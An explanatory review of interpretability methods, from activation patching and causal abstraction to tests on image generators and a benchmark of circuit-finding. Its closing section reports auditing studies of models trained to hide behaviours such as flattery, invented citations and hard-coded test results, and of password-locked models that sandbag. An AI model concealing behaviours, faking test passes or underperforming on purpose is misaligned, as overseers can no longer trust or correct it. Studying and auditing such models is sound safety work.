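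### Swapping a partial sum

The network outputs 6 for the base input, (1, 2, 3), and 16 for the source input, (4, 5, 7). We then run the base input again, but replace its partial sum with the one from the source run. If the network adds the first two numbers first, the partial sum changes from 3 to 9, and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If it adds the last two first, the partial sum changes from 5 to 12, and the output becomes 1 + 12 = 13.

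In activation patching, researchers record the activity of one part of the network during the source run, write it over that part's activity during the base run, and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. The part might be one layer at one token of a language model, or one layer at one denoising step of an image generator.

A single pair of inputs can be misleading, because this pair would also give 13 if the network started with the first and third numbers. A source input of (4, 9, 7) distinguishes all the possibilities.

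| What the network adds first | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 7) | Output after a swap from (4, 9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The first two numbers | 12 | 16 |
| The last two numbers | 13 | 17 |
| The first and third numbers | 13 | 13 |
| All three at once | 16 | 20 |

Even the expected output doesn't prove that the network has added anything yet. If the patched part holds the 4 and the 5 separately, later layers will add them to the 3 and still get 12. Researchers can check by trying to swap only the first number. If the output is then 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the numbers are still separate in that layer.

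### How much of an effect passes through one part

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular part of the network. Let x be the base input, x* the source input, and M(x) the activity of the part under study. Y(x, m) is the output for input x when that part has activity m. Then

total effect = Y(x*, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))

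direct effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

In a network that adds three numbers, starting with the first two, changing the whole input raises the output from 6 to 16, a total effect of 10. Patching only the new partial sum into the original run raises the output to 12, so the indirect effect is 6. Running the changed input with the old partial sum gives 3 + 7 = 10, so the direct effect is 4. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the network only adds, but in most networks they don't.

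Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Researchers now use the method to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that account for some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing every possible circuit in a complex model is infeasible, so existing methods assess components individually. A network with only 100 components has about 10³⁰ subsets.

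Testing components one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose the network keeps two copies of its partial sum and uses the smaller. Patching one copy changes it from 3 to 9, but the other is still 3, so the output doesn't change. Each copy has an indirect effect of zero, although together they carry the whole partial sum. Real language models have similar backups. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which researchers disabled one component and others compensated, so the disabled one seemed to play no part.

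### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives a general definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. An algorithm such as "add the first two numbers, then the third" has its own variables, including the partial sum. It is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation τ, from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, for which every swap satisfies

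τ(network after the swap) = algorithm after the corresponding swap

In the adding example, if changing the algorithm's partial sum from 3 to 9 produces 12, then patching the network must also produce 12. Researchers call these swaps interchange interventions.

Few real networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report how often the two agree. For a set D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s, the interchange intervention accuracy is

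IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the outputs are equal for 700 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 0.7.

Before researchers can swap the partial sum, they have to find it, and it may be spread across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have values (1, 3) in the base run and (7, 6) in the source run, and later layers use 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second as the partial sum. The partial sum is then 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Swapping only the first neuron would give 6.6, and swapping only the second would give 5.4, so neither swap would produce the source run's value of 9.

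Distributed alignment search looks for the right combination automatically. It uses a matrix R that picks out one or more directions, at right angles to each other, in the network's activity h. A swap changes the activity only along those directions:

new h = h(b) + Rᵀ[R · h(s) − R · h(b)]

In the example, R is (0.6, 0.8) and the new activity is (4.6, 7.8), which later layers read as 9. The search starts with an arbitrary R and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce a loss:

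loss = Σ cross-entropy(N(b, s), A(b, s))

Cross-entropy is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights don't change.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without errors. Through layer 4 they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added them. By layer 11 they could swap only the complete sum. In between, the only single account that worked perfectly was the uninformative one in which a swap replaces everything. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while it processes the second.

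Pîslar and colleagues note that an explanation with an accuracy of 0.7 could be mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest that the network may use different methods for different inputs, so they assign each input to an algorithm that fits it and leave the rest unexplained. On a second task, which involved simple logical formulas, no single algorithm of the kind they tested perfectly explained more than half of the inputs, but some combinations explained 75% or 88%. Sorting the inputs makes the claim more precise, but the researchers sorted them using the results of the swaps, so the sorting may not hold for other inputs.

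### Editing a causal model inside a network

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, looked for a causal model of the outside world inside a network. They trained a small language model on text in an invented language about 59,049 imaginary systems. Each system has four variables, and each variable depends on the ones before it:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ (summing over i < j)

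Uⱼ is random noise, and every weight w is −1, 0 or 1. Some of the text reported the results of setting variables to fixed values, and the rest gave answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the systems, the text included only the first kind, but the model still answered counterfactual questions about them with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a program that always guessed the average answer.

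Each system appears in the text only as an arbitrary four-letter code, so the model must have connected the codes with information about the systems. Linear classifiers partly recovered the weights from the model's internal activity. In layer 7, their accuracy ranged from 100% for the easiest weight to 45% for the hardest, compared with 33% for guessing.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted the activity in layer 3 until the classifier's reading of one weight changed from 0 to 1. Several of the model's answers changed, and its answers now matched the correct ones for a system with the new weight, which the researchers had calculated beforehand. The model therefore seems to use the information. But they show only one edited example, so it is unclear how often such edits succeed. The classifier also identified that weight correctly from layer 3 in only 40%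 of unfamiliar systems.

Pearl has argued that networks trained only to predict passively collected data can't go beyond correlations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that passively collected text can describe interventions, as ordinary books and their model's training text do. The model therefore had evidence it would not have gotten from purely observational data.

### Swaps in image generators

Researchers tried internal swaps on image generators before diffusion models became dominant. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) studied a variational autoencoder and several generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Each layer contains many channels, grids of numbers that roughly follow the picture's layout.

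The researchers generated two pictures, copied the values of some channels from the second run into the first, and let the network finish the first picture. They repeated this with many pairs, measured how much each pixel changed on average, and grouped channels that affected similar areas. In generators trained on photographs of faces, this gave three groups, for the face, the hair and the background, and swapping one group could put one person's features under another's hair. Three groups gave over 90% consistency across different subsets of the channels, much more than four groups did. In BigGAN, a larger generator trained on many kinds of object, a swap between a koala and a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree.

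Besserve and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if the original network could have generated the resulting picture from some input. They call a group of channels modular if every value the group takes in ordinary runs can occur with every value of the other channels. Replacing a modular group's values with those from another run therefore always gives a faithful result.

Suppose one group of channels controls the insect in a picture and another controls its surroundings. If ordinary runs produce both butterflies and bees, each on flowers and in hives, then swapping the surroundings gives a picture that the generator could have made anyway. But if ordinary runs produce only butterflies on flowers and bees in hives, the swap puts the network in a state that it never reaches in those runs. The result may be a convincing butterfly in a hive or a meaningless smear. This kind of extrapolation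 may well be useful for drawing objects in new settings, as Besserve and colleagues believe, but it doesn't show what any ordinary input would produce.

Samyadeep Basu and colleagues applied causal mediation to text-to-image models in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They corrupted part of the prompt's representation with noise, restored the original activity in one component at a time, and checked whether the missing object or style came back. In Stable Diffusion's denoising network, many components contributed, and they differed between visual attributes. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, had a clear effect. Changing that layer's weights could remove a concept in under a second. These results show that the information passes through that layer, but not that the model stores its knowledge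 of the subject there, because everything later in the encoder depends on the first layer.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find the parts to change. They trained one for each of three denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each learned its own set of features. One early feature covered a cat's whole face, and strengthening it changed the entire face and fur pattern. Strengthening a late feature, which covered only the eyes, changed their shape and colour but not the rest of the face.

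To check this more widely, they generated pictures from 10,000 prompts and switched off the strongest feature at a single step each time. The last column of the table uses a standard measure of how different two pictures look, where identical pictures score 0.

| Denoising step | Share of the picture the strongest feature covers | Visible change when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Early (899) | 53% | 0.220 |
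| Middle (500) | 30% | 0.020 |
| Late (100) | 27% | 0.002 |

These results fit the evidence from switched prompts that layout settles early and detail late. Kong and colleagues also connected the features into a graph, from whole objects down to details, using a causal discovery algorithm, which infers links from statistical dependence. The interventions test what individual features do, not each link in the graph.

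Some of the interventions were very effective. On prompts designed to elicit nude pictures, weakening the relevant features reduced the rate at which a nudity detector flagged the model's output from 98.7% to 0.66%, with little effect on pictures from ordinary prompts. This is good evidence that the features give control over nudity, but other features, such as those for butterflies or hives, would need their own tests.

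### When several explanations pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues examined whether tests of this kind single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical functions, such as one that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another can check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every circuit and every group of neurons.

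Many explanations passed when researchers tested a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried only two algorithms, and both had an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, each at several different places in the network. Several circuits also reproduced the whole network's behaviour perfectly, and each allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed.

Two binary inputs give only four possible cases and 16 pairs of base and source, so coincidental matches are easy to find. A larger task provides more tests, but there are also far more candidate explanations for a larger network.

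One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a changed input would do, since two explanations that give the same predictions for every relevant change are equally useful. Whether they would also agree on new inputs is a separate question. The reply is a poor one for someone who wants to know which steps the network took. Méloux and colleagues suggest that such a person could adopt stricter criteria or combine several kinds of test.

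Kong and colleagues propose choosing among explanations by causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. They prove that, under certain conditions, any two models that generate the same pictures and meet the required limits on complexity must contain the same concepts, though they may label and scale them differently. The most important condition is that the links between concepts are sparse, meaning that each detailed concept must contribute to some set of broader concepts that share no other detailed concept.

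In their example, a knight and a horse always occur together in the data, so a model will learn them as a single concept. Separating them requires pictures that show one without the other. By the same reasoning, if every butterfly in the training pictures were on a flower, no amount of internal analysis could guarantee finding a butterfly concept without flowers.

The theorem answers the problem of uniqueness only when its conditions hold, and nobody has a list of the true concepts behind photographs to check those conditions against. The experiments also involve a judgement about simplicity. When Kong and colleagues varied how many features the autoencoder could use at once, they got a dense, tangled graph at one extreme and a graph too sparse to explain the cat's face at the other. They preferred a setting in between, which gave an interpretable graph.

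Another objection is that the translation between network and algorithm can be too flexible. Distributed alignment search permits only rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated translations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm.

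The adding example shows roughly why. If every input produces a different internal state, a powerful enough translation can recover the inputs 1, 2 and 3 from that state. It can then compute either partial sum itself, make the swap, and choose an internal state that makes the network print the required answer. It could produce either 12 or 13 this way, so the accuracy would be perfect in both cases even though the translation would be doing the arithmetic.

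Sutter and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They tested untrained language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". With non-linear translations, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise if only linear translations are allowed, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Researchers may therefore miss real structure if they allow only linear translations, but if they allow any translation, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. They did find that as training went on, simpler translations were enough for perfect accuracy.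 That suggests comparing a trained network with an untrained one, because we can't learn what training produced from an explanation that fits both equally well.

### When the intervention changes what happens

A linear swap can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a network that repeats its input could have three hidden neurons. The first and third both hold the input, but the first connects to nothing later. The second is always 0. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second.

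For an input of 5, the neurons are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. For an input of 9, they are (9, 0, 9) and the output is 9. Suppose we take the first run and replace its activity along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally with the activity from the second run. The difference of 4 divides between those two neurons, so they become 7 and 2, the third stays at 5, and the output is 5 + 2 · 2 = 9. The swap produces the other input's output for every pair of inputs, so its accuracy is perfect. But in ordinary runs, only the third neuron affects the output. The swap changes the output through a connection from the second neuron, which has no effect in ordinary runs because that neuron is always 0.

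Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues warned about dormant pathways like this one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). In a reply the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also rules out explanations both sides would accept, and that the illusions found in real models came from how the researchers had trained and evaluated their swaps.

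The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the toy network still shows that they are possible. The illusion is easy to detect in that network because the second neuron is always 0 in ordinary runs but 2 after the swap, which means the swap has put the network into a state that no input produces. Besserve and colleagues' idea of a faithful counterfactual rules out a similar problem in images.

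Kang and colleagues found a case where even a small, natural-looking change made a model work differently. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums such as 111 + 435. The model writes out steps before it answers: 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit in one step, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match, here from 541 to 641.

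On average over five steps, the model did so 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and otherwise gave the original answer. When the researchers let it continue after a change, it often wrote something like "Wait" and corrected the mistake, so perhaps it relies on the written numbers until one of them looks wrong, rather than often ignoring them.

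To test this, they looked at the second addition and controlled the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others.

| Attention pattern | Next number matched the altered digit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs with an altered digit | 14.7% |
| Copied from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

Copying attention patterns from altered runs lowered the figure, so copying alone doesn't raise it. This suggests that in ordinary runs the model probably uses the number it has just written, and that the alteration makes it draw on other tokens. The effect was weaker in most of the other steps, and the experiment covers a simple task. Copying attention is also an intervention and may have side effects.

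Kang and colleagues recommend studying the side effects of interventions directly. In their experiment, someone who edits a digit and lets the model continue can expect the next number to follow the edit about a fifth of the time, but 73.3% is the better guide to whether the model used the digit in the unedited run.

### How well current methods work

Aaron Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 so researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on it. The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and no image generators. Its tasks include the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions.

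In one half of the competition, three teams used eight methods to find circuits. To test a circuit C, the benchmark replaces the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different input. It then measures m, how strongly the network still prefers the right answer to the one that the other input calls for:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

N is the whole network and ∅ is an empty circuit, so a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the network's preference exactly. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and combines the gaps between these values and 1 into a score, where 0 is best.

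| Task and model | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Questions about colours, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Easier science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The methods find circuits that reproduce simple behaviour almost perfectly but do less well on science questions. No competition entry has a score for the harder science questions, so the best result there comes from an existing method.

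A method whose circuits better reproduce a model's behaviour can be worse at finding the right circuit. On the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2, a refined version of a method called edge attribution patching found circuits that behaved more like the full model than another version's did, with a gap of only 0.03 compared with 0.29. The benchmark also includes a network that researchers built to contain a known circuit. The refined version was somewhat worse at recovering that circuit, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.78 for the other version, where a higher score is better.

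In the other half of the competition, entrants had to find translations between a model's internal activity and the variables of an algorithm. The only team to enter submitted two methods and achieved significant gains, partly by using non-linear translations. Sutter and colleagues' results mean that higher accuracy alone can't show whether such a method has found more of the model's own structure. Testing on new sentences rules out a translation that has memorised the old ones, but not one that has itself learned to do the task.

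## Whether internal explanations predict behaviour on new inputs

Swapping activity inside a network shows how the network responds to the swap. An explanation that passes every internal test may still not help predict how the network responds to a changed prompt. One way to check is to use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it, and then run the network on them.

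In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that all claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to give the doctor a gender, and one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. If every doctor in the researchers' examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. A sentence about a male nurse would help distinguish the two, because the neuron should be active only if it responds to gender.

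Real explanations do fail this kind of test. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for refusing requests in a model's activity during chats. The feature didn't carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal explanations can predict a model's mistakes. They used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task, earlier research had identified an internal step that models use when they answer correctly.

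| Task | What the model has to do | Internal step |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Say which of two people receives a gift | Whether the name is first or second |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | One check for each limit |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse |

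Huang and colleagues located each step with distributed alignment search, using only ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. They altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the currency sign or adding typos. They chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether an altered prompt still leads the model through the usual step. Suppose the new prompt says that Wei and Li were at work and Li decided to give someone a book. The answer is Wei, the first name. The researchers take the activity that should represent "first" and put it into a run on an ordinary prompt, in which Anna and Tom were at work and Anna gave someone a pen. The model would normally answer "Tom". If the transplanted activity really represents "first", it should now answer "Anna".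 They repeat this with k ordinary prompts:

score = (1/k) · Σ 1[answer after swap i = expected answer]

A high score suggests that the model handled the new prompt in its usual way, so its answer is probably right.

Another method, value probing, needs less compute. It trains a simple classifier to read the step's value from the model's activity. If the activity on a new prompt clearly matches "first" or "second", the method predicts a correct answer. If it falls between the two or far from both, the method predicts a mistake.

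The researchers compared these methods with two established ones. Confidence scores use the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. Correctness probes are classifiers trained on the model's internal activity when it gives right and wrong answers, and they need no theory of what that activity does.

The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

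The table covers seven of the ten alterations. The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each row, and the probe column shows results for a probe on the last token of the prompt.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
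| RAVEL, template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, but don't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. On the seven rows above, it averages 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best confidence scores.

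The method did much worse on tasks whose workings researchers only partly understand. On unaltered MMLU questions it scored 0.785, slightly below plain confidence at 0.810. The only step it checks there is the choice of an option, so it doesn't measure whether the model knows any law or algebra. On the longer Harry Potter passages it did clearly worse than confidence, and its lead on the reworded request was smaller than the variation between repeated trials. Value probing was erratic, scoring 0.870 on PriceTag with typos but only 0.611 on IOI with Chinese names.

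Counterfactual simulation had the clearest advantage where confidence scores became less reliable. In one version of RAVEL, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate and the best confidence score had an AUC-ROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

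Features that passed more swap tests generally predicted mistakes better too, but some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted mistakes badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early quantities easily whether or not it goes wrong later. A feature can therefore pass every swap test and have little to do with why the model fails.

These methods predict whether an answer is correct, not what it will be. They use the model's activity on the new prompt, so they can flag a doubtful answer after the model has run but can't predict what an untried prompt would produce. Counterfactual simulation has a further difficulty, which is how to determine the expected answer. Researchers can work it out from the new prompt, which requires knowing how to solve the task, or from the model's own reply, in which case a consistent mistake could pass. For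 example, the model could wrongly select "second" and then name the second person.

The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which real use doesn't. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. With equal numbers, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model is wrong only 4% of the time, the figure is

(0.04 · 0.8) / (0.04 · 0.8 + 0.96 · 0.2) ≈ 0.14

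so six out of seven warnings would be false alarms, even though the method's AUC-ROC hadn't changed.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to predicting outputs. They trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())". Every false string failed both conditions. A network could therefore label all the training data correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. The two rules give different labels for "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

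Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but they disagreed about the new ones. Some counted brackets, some mostly checked the nesting, and 18 of the simplest networks judged new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. Those 18 can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong, so no test on ordinary strings could have revealed it.

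Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in each network's attention weights as it classified ordinary strings. Each layer computes several sets of these weights, called heads. In some heads, the weights separated the positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all the others, which is the information needed to check nesting.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested new strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings lacked such a head. The researchers also tested their predictors on networks they had not used to fit them. The table gives AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a predictor ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

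| Basis for the prediction | Random networks left out | All networks with one combination of training settings left out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's training settings were the best predictor of its behaviour on new inputs when the researchers had already seen other networks trained the same way. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, predictions based on the settings were hardly better than guessing, but signs inside the network still helped.

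The researchers then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In networks where a head consistently picked out the badly nested positions, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected. But the more common kind of head switched between attending more to the badly nested positions and attending more to the others, depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely when attention was disabled, so the heads had been weakening the rule even though their presence reliably indicated it.

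A second experiment used 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the sentence's structure produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces a question starting with "Doesn't". An attention pattern on ordinary sentences predicted which kind of question a model would produce with an AUC-ROC of 0.76, but disabling that pattern had almost no effect.

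Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, and these heads look like a counterexample. But Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model, while Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task. A by-product of learning a rule can be a good sign of that rule across hundreds of similar networks. This kind of evidence is hard to get for a commercial model, since nobody has hundreds of versions of FLUX that differ in how they treat butterflies.

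### Why some image generators can draw extra objects

The best evidence for image generators concerns a simpler request than a butterfly in a hive. Bradley (2025) studied when a model trained on pictures of up to three objects can draw seven or nine, in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*.

Bradley's explanation uses the score, which is the gradient of log probability that guides denoising and has a value for each pixel. She calls it a local conditional score if its value at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels, usually nearby, and on only one or a few of the conditions in the request.

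Suppose each condition, such as "an object here", controls its own patch of the picture and affects nothing else. The probability of the whole picture is then a product:

p(x|c₁, …, cₖ) = p(rest) · p(patch 1|c₁) · … · p(patch k|cₖ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Changing one pixel in patch 2 changes only one term in that sum, log p(patch 2|c₂), so the score at that pixel depends only on patch 2 and its condition c₂. Adding independent noise to every pixel doesn't connect the patches, so the same is true at every denoising step. A network that has learned how to draw one object around a marked spot can apply the same rule at nine spots, because the score around each spot doesn't depend on the other eight. Bradley also proves the converse, that if a score divides up in exactly this way, its distribution is such a product.

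The proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce a score like this, since many other rules also fit pictures of one to three objects. Bradley trained models on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and varied how she gave each model the objects' locations. She also built two models whose networks could only produce local scores. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw.

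| How the model receives locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| A grid marking one object at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A list of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A grid marking one object, with locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| A list of coordinates, with locality enforced | not tested | 9 | not tested |

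These figures are generous, because a model only had to succeed sometimes at each number up to the limit.

Bradley measured how strongly the score at a pixel responded to distant pixels and conditions. Of the models trained on one to three objects, the one that could draw seven relied on nearby conditions in the early, noisy steps, while the two that failed did not. Across a wider set of models, and at different points in training, locality was associated with the ability to draw extra objects. She took these measurements with four marked locations, more than the models had seen in training, so the measurements don't show that we could have predicted the outcome from familiar requests alone.

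The results from enforcing a local score are stronger evidence. The theory predicted that making the score local would help, and a model that had failed at three objects succeeded at nine after this change, with the same training pictures and location information.

It's less clear how much of this applies to ordinary text-to-image models. Bradley examined SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, with a prompt for a dog to the left of a horse and a cat to the horse's right. Removing a word changed the score by similar amounts in different parts of the picture, so the effect of the word "left" was not concentrated on the left side. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places. The effect of a hive would be even harder to confine to one patch, because being inside a hive changes the light and background everywhere, including the light on the butterfly.

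The theory can also apply to a network's internal features, where style and subject might be separate even though they share every pixel. Bradley tested a condition that requires the effects of different concepts to be at right angles (a similarity of zero). In SDXL, concepts from different categories, such as an animal and an art style, had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 within a category. This shows some separation, but the similarities are still far from zero. Even similarities of zero wouldn't have proved the structure she was looking for, and she describes the SDXL experiments as only suggestive.

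### What auditors find with different kinds of access

Outside the laboratory, an auditor usually doesn't know which rule or behaviour to look for. Researchers study this situation with blind audits, in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was trained further to make it less likely to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a language model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated every target 16 times with each tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the target's behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

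With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with tools in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned the target's outputs.

| Helper model's inputs | Auditor's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain text for the target to continue, without a chat format | 58.0 |
| Conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Questions with the target's reply already begun | 51.6 |

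None of these tools examines the model's internals, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window either. When the auditor had to come up with its own inputs, the same three kinds of access gave 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying more varied inputs.

The five tools that read or changed the target's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets. These targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On targets with the stronger training, these tools made the auditor slightly worse. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training.

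An auditor can miss a behaviour if it doesn't try the inputs that trigger it. For example, the target praised everything that researchers from Anthropic showed it and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic could have had many conversations with it without noticing. The internal tools didn't help, possibly because most of them used the target's activity on 50 general prompts that wouldn't trigger the behaviour. But when the target had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

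That case also suggests that training data can be useful. The invented users resembled those in the target's training conversations, so the auditor had in effect recovered part of the data from the outputs. We can't say how much the full data would have helped, because AuditBench didn't compare auditors who had it with auditors who didn't. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams detected a hidden objective in a language model.

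Sometimes an internal tool produced useful evidence that the auditor didn't use. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect this auditor's limits. The targets also came from one base model, and researchers had deliberately given them narrow behaviours, which may be easier to find than behaviours that arise by accident.

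Access to a model's weights also lets researchers train the model further. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they conceal an ability during a test. A red team produced five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people, who didn't know the password, had to find those two.

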